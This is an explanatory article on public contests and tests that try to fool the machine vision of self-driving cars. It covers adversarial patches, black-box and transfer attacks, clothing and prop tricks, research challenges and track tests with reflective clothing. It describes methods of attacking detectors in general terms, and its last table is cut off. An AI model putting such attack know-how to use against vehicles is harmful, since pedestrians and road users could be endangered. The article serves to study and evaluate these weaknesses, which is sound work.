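# Public contests to fool the machine vision of self-driving cars

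## How does a driving system recognise what is around it, and how can it be fooled?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car using data from cameras and other sensors. Its perception system turns that data into a list of objects, lanes and signs using neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise things from large numbers of labelled examples. These networks are usually right, but they occasionally make mistakes that no human driver would. Security researchers look for these mistakes, and some organisers have invited outsiders to join the search through games, hacking competitions, research contests and tests on real vehicles. Contestants wear odd clothes, print patterns, alter roads and signs or send false signals to a sensor. They succeed when the software misses something, mislabels it or detects something that isn't there, in a case that a person would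 get right.

How much such a success matters depends on what the rest of the car does with the error.

### One pedestrian, from camera to brakes

Take some round, invented figures. A woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13 metres a second, a little under 30 miles an hour. The car's camera takes 20 pictures, or frames, a second. In each frame she is a patch of coloured pixels with no distance attached. A lidar, if the car has one, measures the distance directly: it fires pulses of infrared laser light and times the echo (about 267 billionths of a second at 40 metres), and the echoes build up a cloud of 3D points in the rough shape of her body. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It also gives her speed and copes with fog and rain, but at a coarser resolution, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, explain. (The title stands for "systematisation of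 knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security.)

The camera frame goes to a detector, a neural network that finds objects in an image. For each object, it gives a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Khan and colleagues write this output as a set of triples (*b*, class, *s*). The woman's entry might be a box around her figure, the label "pedestrian" and a score of 0.9. The detector also produces many low-scoring candidates from shadows, litter bins and reflections, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable. Engineers therefore set a threshold, here 0.5, and the software discards everything below it.

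If the woman wears a coat whose pattern lowers her score to 0.45, the camera still records her in full, and the detector may still produce the box. But her entry is removed from the list because her score is below the threshold of 0.5, and this is all "not detected" means. There is no warning, because the list without her is the same as the list for an empty road. A coat that lowered her score from 0.9 to 0.55 would not have changed the list, even though that is most of the drop needed to remove her. A claim to have fooled a detector is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

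In a car with several sensors, the software has to combine their data into one estimate of the surroundings, a step known as sensor fusion. Early fusion joins the raw or lightly processed data before a network searches it for objects, for example by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image. Late fusion gives each sensor its own detector and matches the boxes afterwards. Two boxes count as one object if the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a set value. If only the lidar detects the woman, the system keeps her on its list if its rule for unmatched boxes accepts an object from either sensor, but drops her if the rule requires both to agree. Khan and colleagues therefore treat the fusion logic itself as a target.

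The list then passes to a tracker, which links the woman in this frame to the woman in the last one and estimates her motion. A common design, the Kalman filter, predicts her next position and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. If none arrives, the tracker can keep predicting her position for, say, ten frames before deleting her. An earlier survey, *SoK* (2022), describes the next module, prediction, as using an obstacle's type, size, position, orientation and speed to work out its likely path. The planner uses that path and the car's own location to choose a route for the next few seconds, and the controller converts the route into steering and braking. Each module treats the previous one's output as correct, so if the woman is not on the list, the planner can choose a route straight through her.

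One missed frame won't cause that, though. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop (13² divided by 2 × 7), ignoring any delay before the brakes act. It covers 0.65 metres per frame, so the camera takes about 43 frames, over roughly two seconds, between when she steps out and the last point at which the car can stop for her. The coat has to keep her off the list for nearly all of that time, while she grows larger in the image and the viewing angle changes.

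Some cars lack such separable stages. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also lists an end-to-end design, in which a single model maps sensor data directly to control actions. *AD²* (2026) studies end-to-end systems that optimise perception and planning jointly. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, falls between the modular and end-to-end designs. One network takes its camera images and produces lane lines, the vehicle ahead and planned controls together, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In a fully end-to-end car there may be no list for the woman to vanish from, and an outsider can only watch what the car does. Most of the research still concerns modular systems, which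 were the subject of 50 of the 54 attack papers counted in *SoK*.

### Surprises, tricks and computed patterns

A perception system can fail without being attacked, because some innocent inputs are unfamiliar or difficult. A small grey animal on grey tarmac at night is hard for cameras to detect, since they depend on ambient light and contrast. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, named low-light detection as a main obstacle to longer night hours for the company's driverless taxis. Roadworks and police officers can also be difficult inputs. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026. One was issued because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes, and the other came after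 a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. The fault there may lie in planning as much as in perception. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues put failures in bad weather and similar conditions under functional testing and don't call them attacks.

A person can also try to deceive the software without any computation. The best-documented cases come from outside driving. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. It also describes phishing websites whose makers evaded an automatic detector by cropping, masking or blurring images. On a road, the equivalent would be someone who crosses under a blanket, guessing that the detector was trained on few images of people covered that way.

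Making an optimised pattern requires a computer. The attacker starts with a design, measures a detector's score, adjusts the colours to lower the score, and repeats this many times. The result often looks like garish abstract art, but a person will still see a pedestrian wearing it.

A trick differs from a surprise only in the person's intentions. Someone walking home from a fancy-dress party in a dinosaur suit gives the camera the same pixels as a contestant who chose that suit to beat a detector. So when a contestant finds a cheap costume that fools the detector, the result is also evidence about ordinary accidents. An optimised pattern is much weaker evidence about accidents, because almost nobody would wear one by chance. It is mainly evidence about the danger from a deliberate attacker.

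### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen to make a model err where a person would not. This definition includes both the blanket and the computed coat, but not the grey cat. Much of the research uses a narrower, mathematical definition. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) starts with an image *x*₀ and looks for an altered image *x*₀ + Δ that the model gets wrong, where ‖Δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Here ‖Δ‖ₚ is the size of the change and ε is a small limit on it. Under one common measure of size, no pixel may change by more than ε, so that a person doesn't notice the alteration. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

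That condition suits digital files, where the attacker can edit each pixel. A physical attack changes objects in the camera's view, usually with an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern computed by optimisation to cause errors when the camera captures it. The constraint on a patch is nearly the opposite of the one on a digital image. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker change pixels by any amount, but only inside a restricted region, such as the face of a sign or the front of a shirt. The pattern must also work despite printing, distance, viewing angle, changing light and the limits of the camera. NIST adds that detectors are harder to fool than networks that give one label to a whole picture, because the attack has to work across many candidate boxes of different sizes.

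Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's inner workings and calculate which change of colour will lower the score fastest. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs. The search is faster if these include the confidence score, which shows whether each change helped, than if they give only the final answer. NIST notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. It also recognises intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its learned values.

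Someone who wants to fool a commercial car may not be able to make even a thousand queries, because the car doesn't display its scores. The remaining option is transfer, in which an attack built against one model also works on another. The contestant downloads a public detector and designs the coat against it with full white-box access, hoping that the car's own network shares the weakness, though it may not.

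The attack success rate is the share of trials, usually image frames, in which the attack causes the intended error. A component-level evaluation uses this rate to measure the attack's effect on the detector's output. A system-level evaluation checks whether the attack makes the whole vehicle hit something, break a traffic rule or otherwise violate its safety requirements, following the definition used by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues.

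A coat that hides the woman from the camera in most frames may still not prevent the car from braking in time. Over the full 40 metres the camera takes about 62 frames. Suppose the coat hides her in 43 of them, a success rate of roughly 70 per cent. If those are the first 43, the car has still not detected her when it reaches the last point at which it could stop in time. If the misses are spread evenly over the approach, the system detects her in about every third frame, a tracker that bridges short gaps keeps following her, and the car brakes early. A contest that counts frames would score both cases the same. In *SoK*, a survey that follows errors from the sensor through to the vehicle's motion, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) state that success against a component does not guarantee harm from the system. They therefore grade attacks by continuity, and reserve the top grade for errors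 that recur reliably in every frame.

A driving system can also detect obstacles that aren't there. False lidar signals, for example, can cause this error, and the car may then brake hard on an open road with traffic behind it.

### Who is driving, and with which sensors

Failing to detect a pedestrian is more dangerous when no human is also watching the road. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, sorts vehicles into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, the human drives and monitors throughout, and the system only assists. At Level 3, the system drives, but the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

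Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision, is a form of driver assistance, and NHTSA also lists a pedestrian version in that category. A coat that defeats the system removes a backup, but the driver is still responsible and should already have braked. A driverless car has no driver to do this. NHTSA's website still says that every car on sale in the United States needs an attentive driver, but that is becoming outdated. Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy the Cybercab, with deliveries planned for December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

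Cars also differ in their sensors. Waymo (2024) announced that its sixth-generation driverless system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping fields of view, and Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is limited. Tesla, by contrast, began removing radar from its cars in 2021, dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022 and fits no lidar to its production models, DonanımHaber reports.

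Some camera-only cars are driverless, while others only assist a human driver. Tesla's camera-only cars operate without a human backup in Texas, where the number of registered autonomous Teslas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). In California, Tesla's robotaxis had safety drivers behind the wheel at the time of the ride described in Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

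Whether a printed coat can fool a car depends heavily on the car's sensors. Ink changes what a camera records but does little to the shape of a body, so a lidar would still return a person-sized cluster of points. The outcome would then depend on how the car combines the camera and lidar data. A camera-only car has no lidar data to check against. Attacks on lidar take more equipment. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) mentions laser diodes, photodiodes and industrial-grade 3D printers, and describes camera patches as more affordable. I expect any contest open to the general public to be mostly about cameras.

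### The forms a contest can take

The simplest contest is a game in which players try to lower a detector's score in front of a webcam or on a screen. They need no expertise or car, and the result applies only to the detector. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), a format from computer security, teams score points by solving set attack or defence tasks. The organisers choose the target, which may be a model on its own or a simulated vehicle with a planner and brakes, and how much of its code the teams may read.

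Research leaderboards rank entries by a fixed measure on a common set of data. If the organisers keep the target model hidden, entrants have to rely on transfer. The target can be a detector or a driving vision-language model, which uses camera images to answer questions about road scenes in words. A track test puts a real car on closed ground, usually with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, and records whether the car stops. This comes closest to testing what most people care about, but each run needs a vehicle, a crew and a stretch of empty road, so track tests tend to have few runs.

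## What public contests have been proposed, and what are they meant to show?

In *School of Fish Test*, Brad Templeton proposed a trial to convince people who doubt that self-driving cars are safe. A sceptic drives an ordinary car on a track among a swarm of different types of robot cars, and can swerve, brake suddenly or drive against the traffic. The robot cars pass if the sceptic can't hit one of them or get one to hit the sceptic's car. In another version, the sceptic walks into the traffic and tries to touch a car, like a diver trying to touch a fish in a school. Templeton had proposed the test by October 2009, when he wrote in *Nissan emulates school of fish, and Singularity Summit Robocar notes* that it would also show the public when the cars had reached a certain level of safety.

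A car needs much more than good vision to pass. In Templeton's outline, the car's software sorts everything nearby into groups that move differently, such as able pedestrians, animals and human-driven cars. It then forecasts where each one is probably going and where it could go, given that a person can only run so fast and a car can't stop instantly. If something could enter the car's planned path, the software prepares an escape route, such as a gap in the next lane.

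The escape route matters because a car sometimes can't brake in time. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 13 metres a second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If a woman standing 8 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of its path runs into the road at 5 metres a second, she is in front of the car after 0.6 seconds. Even if the car brakes the instant she moves, it reaches her after about 0.8 seconds, still doing more than 7 metres a second. To avoid her, it must have slowed down before she moved or have somewhere to swerve.

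So the test covers prediction and evasion as well as vision, and a collision wouldn't by itself show which had failed. For example, a sceptic on foot could wear fancy dress. If a car hit them, the detector might have missed them because of the costume, or the planner might have left too small a gap.

The pass mark is also stricter than road driving requires, because a pedestrian can walk up and touch a car that has correctly stopped for them. Templeton accepts that some collisions may be unavoidable, such as when a car right alongside turns sharply, and that dense two-way traffic may leave too little room. He also notes that there will be few volunteers until the cars can readily pass.

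### Models against attacks

Researchers proposed two contests in 2018 that used only pictures, not cars. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition for NIPS 2018, a large machine learning conference. Some entrants would submit a model that names the main object in a small picture. Others would submit a program that tries to fool such models, and the organisers' servers would run these programs against the models for months.

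Each attack starts with a picture and looks for the smallest change that makes the model name the wrong object. The organisers measure the size of a change by its L2 distance, which means squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A model *m* then gets the score

ModelScore(*m*) = median over pictures *s* of [ min over attacks *a* of ‖*ŝ*ₐ − *s*‖₂ ]

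where *ŝ*ₐ is the altered picture that attack *a* produces, and *a* runs over the five best attacks in the contest. Suppose those five need changes of size 4, 6, 3, 9 and 7 to fool a model on one picture. The model is only as strong as its result against the best of them, so it gets a 3 for that picture, and its final score is the median of such numbers over all the pictures. High scores are good for models. An attack's score is the median size of its own changes against the five best models, so attackers want low ones.

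The attacker sees only the model's final answer, with no confidence score, and may query it at most 1,000 times per picture. Brendel and colleagues chose these limits with real systems in mind. They wrote that existing attacks had posed little threat to autonomous cars, partly because the cars don't reveal confidence values or other internal information. They also wanted attackers to aim at particular models, which the previous year's contest had not allowed. A model can seem robust just because the attacks on it were weak, so they borrowed the principle from cryptography that a model should be tested with attacks designed specifically against it.

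This contest ran from July to November 2018 and drew well over three thousand submissions, according to a later paper, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020). The defence track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. The winning models resisted attacks much better than the organisers' starting models, as long as the attackers kept to the contest's limits. Against attackers with full white-box access, only a small part of the improvement remained.

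The attacks also improved, and with a thousand queries per picture the winning ones came much closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the organisers' examples had. Both first-place attack teams relied on attacks transferring from models they had trained themselves. The organisers concluded that developers shouldn't assume a deployed system is safe just because it hides its internals or limits queries.

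That conclusion also applies to commercial cars, but the rest applies poorly because the pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, the models gave each picture a single label, and the attacks were digital rather than physical.

### Birds and bicycles

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected to the rule that an attacker starts with a given picture and may alter it only slightly. They found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed this rule. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to follow it, and couldn't find a compelling one. Spammers and malware authors build whatever gets through, and someone altering a road sign can use stickers as large as they like.

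Ian Goodfellow, one of that paper's authors, was also among the organisers of a contest that dropped the restriction. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced it for Google in September 2018. Its target was the confident mistake. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system is confident that there is nobody in front of it when there is. To make the problem as easy as possible for defenders, they reduced it to telling birds from bicycles. Their plan worked like this:

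1. A defender submits a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, along with its source code and learned values. To qualify, the model may abstain on at most 20 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures, and it must get the others right. It must also withstand every attack picture submitted so far.
2. Every few weeks a review board picks promising defences and puts a small prize on breaking each one. Teams can also put up the money for their own.
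3. Attackers study the code and send in any picture they like. It can be a photograph, a 3D rendering or something they have pasted together.
4. At the end of each week the organisers publish the new pictures and show them to at least three human judges. A picture counts only if every judge is certain that it shows one of the two things and not the other. The object must be real, whole and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture. These conditions rule out a bird riding a bicycle.
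5. If the judges agree on "bird" and the model answered "bicycle", the defence is broken. One such error is enough. Abstaining never counts as an error on an attack picture.
6. The first defence to last 90 days unbroken, counted from when it had a prize on it, wins half the prize pool. The other half goes to attackers.

The human judges have to check what each image shows because attackers may submit any image. If attackers could only slightly change a few pixels in a picture of a bird, everyone could assume that it still showed a bird. A clothing contest would need the same check, since people may not recognise a contestant under a cardboard box as a person.

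Abstention is harder to apply to driving. A model with low confidence about a picture can decline to answer without consequence, but a moving car must still act. It can slow down when its software has low confidence, but it can't do so for one in every five ordinary objects, so the contest's 20 per cent allowance would be far too high on a road.

The full contest seems never to have opened. The organisers first ran a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed attacks, and promised to open the full contest once someone had conclusively beaten them. According to the leaderboard of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a standard network with no defence kept its accuracy on ordinary pictures but fell to 1.6 per cent and 4 per cent against two of the attacks. In January 2019 Xin Li and Hongyang Zhang, whose team had won the defence track of the Adversarial Vision Challenge, entered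 a model that scored 95 per cent or more on every test, though the full contest would have allowed no errors. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato reached 100 per cent on every test.

In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking this result and preparing to launch, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, and *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a Good First Issue directory entry updated in December 2025, lists nothing later. There is no sign that anyone competed for the 90-day prize.

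Nobody knows how the model that scored 100 per cent in the warm-up would have fared against people free to send any picture they liked. The warm-up used fixed attacks, and Brown and colleagues had warned that these would invite defences tailored to them. They wrote a trivial defence to demonstrate this, which added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1. It stopped two of the three attacks.

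### Paying outsiders to find faults

Unlike a contest, which has winners and usually a closing date, a bounty pays anyone who reports a fault that meets the rules, for as long as the scheme runs. Software companies have long paid bounties for security bugs, and Brundage and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, proposed extending them to bias and safety problems in AI systems. Quoted in Global Government Forum's *AI experts call for bias bounties to boost ethics scrutiny*, they cautioned that some faults are hard to find even with a bounty, and that too few people may take part to give strong assurance. FAS, an American science-policy organisation, wants AI bounties combined with legal protection for researchers who expose faults.

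Such bounties now exist for chatbots and AI agents. OpenAI (2026) opened a public one in March 2026. Under its rules, a report that an attacker's text can hijack someone's AI agent counts only if the attack works at least half the time. Under a similar rule for cars, a coat that hid its wearer from the car's vision system on one approach in ten would earn nothing, even though that failure rate would matter to someone who crosses the road every day.

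None of these schemes invites the public to dress up and fool a car. Among the proposals with real vehicles, Templeton's, with its sceptic on foot, comes closest. *Testing AI pedestrian detection* (Ringert, 2019) describes a class exercise without vehicles, in which high-school students earned points for fooling a pedestrian detector. Some students went undetected in a normal pose.

Forum users have raised the idea of wearing a pattern in traffic, usually as a worry. In 2019 a reader commenting on *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras with Patchwork Color Printout* (2019), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, imagined crossing a road with such a printout and being run over by a car that couldn't see them. Another reader joked that with luck the car might take them for a building and steer around it. A car can avoid a pedestrian it has mislabeled, because she is still on its planner's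 list of objects.

### What would the public add?

One reason to hold an open contest, even though manufacturers test their own cars, is that outsiders try things the makers didn't imagine. For example, *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023) describes how people discovered, without any contest, that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, which required no knowledge of neural networks.

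The record of organised contests is less encouraging. In a 2023 study of safety bounties, the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked at a 2022 contest in which OpenAI asked the public to report bad outputs from ChatGPT. The contest drew 1,500 entries, and OpenAI awarded 20 prizes. One researcher thought that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, although they supplied more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the contest.

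More examples of known problems can still be useful. Rethink Priorities suggests counting how often each type of fault turns up, because the common ones are probably the easiest to exploit. Counting seems especially useful for clothing. If 200 amateurs try whatever is in their wardrobes and 30 of them defeat a detector with long hooded coats, the makers learn that the fault is likely to be common in winter, even if an engineer had already thought of hooded coats.

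Another benefit of contests is that the testers are independent. Salaried testers have reasons to go easy on their employer's product, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that avoiding such incentives was among the largest advantages of bounties. Templeton makes a related argument about the audience, that sceptics who don't trust a company's statistics may be persuaded by spending an afternoon trying and failing to hit its cars.

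Even if the sceptic makes 300 attempts that afternoon and never touches a car, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 100, because a car that fails that often has a roughly 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even this conclusion assumes that the attempts resemble the situations people worry about. A failure rate of 1 in 100 would be terrible on a public road, although the attempts on the track are much harder to handle than ordinary traffic.

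A single success for the sceptic proves a lot more, since it refutes the claim that the cars can avoid anything. Brown and colleagues built their contest around the same asymmetry: a defender loses after one error and wins by going 90 days without one. But 90 days without an error show little if no skilled attackers took part, so they planned to spend half the prize money on attackers. An organiser who wanted to reassure people about a car would also have to pay attackers, and report how many people tried, what they tried and how much they knew.

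### Does a public contest teach attackers?

Anyone can learn from the winning entry, including people who want to cause a crash. Rethink Priorities lists the spread of harmful knowledge as one reason bounties might come to do more harm than good as AI systems become more capable.

The standard precaution is to tell manufacturers before publicising an attack. Researchers in Tübingen designed a colour patch that disrupts optical flow systems, which estimate motion from video. They warned the major car makers several months before presenting it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' announcement *Color patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track*. Rethink Priorities advises organisers to publish their disclosure policy before anyone enters. For contests open to the public, it recommends that they publish every submission they judge safe.

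A head start helps only if the makers can use it, though. Rethink Priorities expects bounties to achieve less for AI than for ordinary software because faults in AI systems are harder to fix quickly. Publishing all attacks weekly was harmless when the task was telling birds from bicycles, but with cars already on the road, it could give people a working attack months before the fault is repaired. Keeping everything secret has a drawback too, because a company that demands silence in return for prize money may buy off people who would otherwise have warned the public.

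How dangerous the knowledge is depends on the trick. Someone who uses a costume that hides them from a car mainly endangers themselves. The danger to other people is greater if the trick makes cars brake or swerve, or if it can hide something other than the wearer, such as a broken-down lorry. It seems reasonable to publish costume results early and withhold the others until the makers have had time to respond.

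### Couldn't anyone just knock over a stop sign?

Some people think the subject is a distraction because it is already easy to cause a crash. *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier, 2017) reported the best-known sign trick, in which stickers made software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no expertise and defeats the detector every time, in any light and from any angle.

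The web comic xkcd made a similar point in a February 2018 strip, transcribed in explain xkcd's *Self-Driving Issues*. A character worries that someone could paint false lanes or drop a cut-out pedestrian onto a motorway, then realises that this would work on human drivers too. Another suggests that this doesn't happen because most people aren't murderers. In 2019, a reader called Solaric argued the case at length in a comment on Schneier's *Another Attack Against Driverless Cars*, a post from that year about drones that flashed fake road signs at a driver-assistance system. Solaric wrote that society accepts that anyone can remove a sign and punishes those who do, and that it should treat physical attacks on driverless cars the same way.

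Another reader of that post, Thunderbird, replied that humans provide a check which machines lack, because they would notice a repainted road and report it rather than follow the new line into a cliff. This is right about attacks that look absurd to a person, but less convincing when a driver has no time to think. A driver who meets a cardboard child at motorway speed may well swerve before realising what it is.

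Thunderbird also argued that attacks on automated systems scale, whereas a mugger can rob only one person at a time. Solaric had said that physical attacks don't scale, because somebody has to be there. Both are partly right about printed patterns. A pattern that fools one car will probably fool others running the same software, and anyone can copy the file, but somebody still has to take a print to each road where it is meant to work.

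The better reply is that the objection assumes an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs blow over in the wind and that many shops sell T-shirts with speed limit signs on them. Cars have to cope with both, whether or not anyone means harm. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) has since described an attack that puts an adversarial stop-sign pattern on pedestrians' clothes, but a shopper could produce a cruder version by accident.

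The objection is therefore strong against a contest to find the subtlest alteration of a sign, because a vandal has no need for subtlety, but weak against a contest using clothes and props that people might wear or carry anyway. Removing a stop sign affects human drivers too, and the law against it protects everybody. A pedestrian in a dinosaur suit is obvious to any human driver, but a driverless car might fail to detect her, and laws that deter vandals would not prevent that.

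## Can ordinary clothes, postures and props hide a pedestrian?

In July 2023, visitors to M Shed, a museum in Bristol, tried to cross a pretend street without a camera recognising them as pedestrians. The Japanese artist Tomo Kihara and the British designer Daniel Coppen made the game, "How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car". Players used only their own bodies and props such as traffic cones and boxes, without the help of computed patterns. The game was one of six installations in a programme run by Watershed (2023), a Bristol arts organisation, and each team received £45,000 to build a prototype.

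### Crossing the street on all fours

A large screen shows the camera's view of the players, with a percentage beside each one. Ars Electronica's *How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car* explains that the percentage is the system's confidence that the player is a pedestrian. Players lose if their percentage goes above a set limit and win if they get across without exceeding it.

The game uses a Single Shot Detector (SSD), according to designboom's *this street-based game challenges you to get hit by a self-driving car*. An SSD produces all its boxes, labels and scores in one pass through the network, so it is fast enough for live video. Anyone can download this general-purpose design, and no carmaker tuned the game's version for driving.

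Stealth Optional's *IRL safety game tasks civilians with not getting hit by self-driving cars* describes the makers' video of the Bristol games. Undisguised players typically scored about 75 per cent, judging by the video. People in it evaded detection with bicycles, cones and boxes, and one woman got across with two pushchairs. Kotaku's *Toss Yourself In Front Of A Moving Car* mentions two other tricks, rolling on the ground and shuffling sideways on all fours under a coat. Most of these tricks disrupt a person's outline, especially the two legs and the round head.

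Ordinary clothes, postures and props don't reliably hide a pedestrian, though a promotional video will naturally over-represent the successes. Kotaku's writer put one cone on her head and one on each arm, pressed her legs together and hopped, but the detector recognised her as a human within seconds. She lost several more games, and only a few of the players she watched won.

Some wins would also matter less than others on a real road. Hackaday's *Art Exhibit Lets You Hide From Self-Driving Cars* (2024) reports that when the game came to San Francisco in March 2024, a journalist walked across behind a stop sign and the detector labelled him "fire". In the game, that counts the same as going undetected, but a car might well brake for a fire. The case of the woman with the pushchairs is more worrying, because the detector seems to have missed her altogether and because parents cross roads like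 that every day.

Kihara and Coppen hope that the wins will expose failures to detect small children and wheelchair users. That is plausible, but Ars Electronica's description gives no detection rates for either group. Footage of the wins could help to test this, and it is the footage a developer would most want. Winners choose whether to donate it for training or delete it, but Kotaku's writer noticed that several ran out of time to choose, so the system deleted their footage by default.

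The makers don't claim to have fooled real cars. Hackaday reports their caveat that vehicles with lidar are much harder to fool, although many Teslas on the road rely on cameras. Developers of driverless cars had considered crawling pedestrians long before the game. Fortune's *Google at SXSW* (2016) describes how a Google team whose job was to invent strange situations simulated people "snailing" across the road on their bellies. Simulating a crawler tests how the car responds, but it tests the car's vision only if the simulation produces realistic camera images.

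### The same kind of detector in a classroom

Ringert's 2019 school exercise used a version of the SSD detector small enough for a phone. Four teams each devised up to five ways for a person to go undetected. The ways had to differ, so a team could hide behind a sheet of paper only once. A team earned a point if someone stood in view, 4 metres from the camera, and the detector missed them for at least five seconds.

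Some teams scored five out of five, while different students two weeks earlier had scored at most two. Ringert points to the lighting, since sunlight came in from one side on the day of the higher scores and the earlier room had artificial light. The students and their ideas also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. If lighting was responsible, a high score is only partly due to the contestant, and a costume that wins in one room may lose in another.

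Five seconds is demanding because, at 20 frames a second, it means 100 missed frames in a row, while the pedestrian in the earlier example had to stay hidden for about 43. But the students' camera stood still. A person looks ten times as tall at 4 metres as at 40, and a car travelling at 13 metres a second covers the last 4 metres in about a third of a second, which is far too little time to brake. Neither the game nor the exercise tested the distances at which a car has to start braking.

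### Reflective clothing on the test track

Tests of production cars cover those distances. Three recent tests varied the dummy's clothes but kept it upright, and high-visibility clothes caused the most trouble.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The cars were a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy on a crossing at night, and only its automatic emergency braking could prevent a collision. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

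- a black top and trousers
- the same with a reflective running jacket
- the black clothes with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, around the limbs and joints
- a white top and trousers.

The jacket and strips were retroreflective, meaning they reflect light back towards its source, in this case the car's headlights. The street lighting was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends for crossings. The dummy crossed from either side of the road, and the researchers tested each combination up to three times, for a total of 167 runs.

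The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The Subaru hit it once in 53. For the separate outfits, IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. A figure of 0 means that the car hit the dummy every time without slowing, and anything below 100 means that it hit the dummy at least once. These are the results for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams:

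| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run with black clothes, white clothes or the jacket. It hit the dummy only once, with the strips at 10 lux, after slowing by more than 80 per cent.

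The hit rate alone makes some of these results look worse than they are. A car that slows by 95 per cent, from 40 km/h to 2 km/h, before touching the dummy counts as a collision just like one that hits it at 40. The averages are also rough, because each comes from about four to six runs. They are too rough to show that the Honda detects white clothes better in dimmer light. The results for the strips are much more reliable, since neither car slowed in any run, under any lighting.

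The Honda had earned "advanced", IIHS's second-best rating, in the institute's standard night test, where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. The same model never braked when the dummy wore the reflective jacket.

### Better at night, but not in every outfit

In October 2025 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, published a similar test with different cars. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* repeated a night test from 2019 with newer versions of the same four models. Each car approached a walking adult dummy at 25 mph on an unlit track with its low beams on. The test driver lifted off the accelerator when the car gave a warning but never touched the brake.

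AAA made five runs per car with the dummy in ordinary clothes and five with it in "Class 3" clothing, the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that US road workers wear. It then repeated the runs by day. The table shows in how many of each five runs the car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
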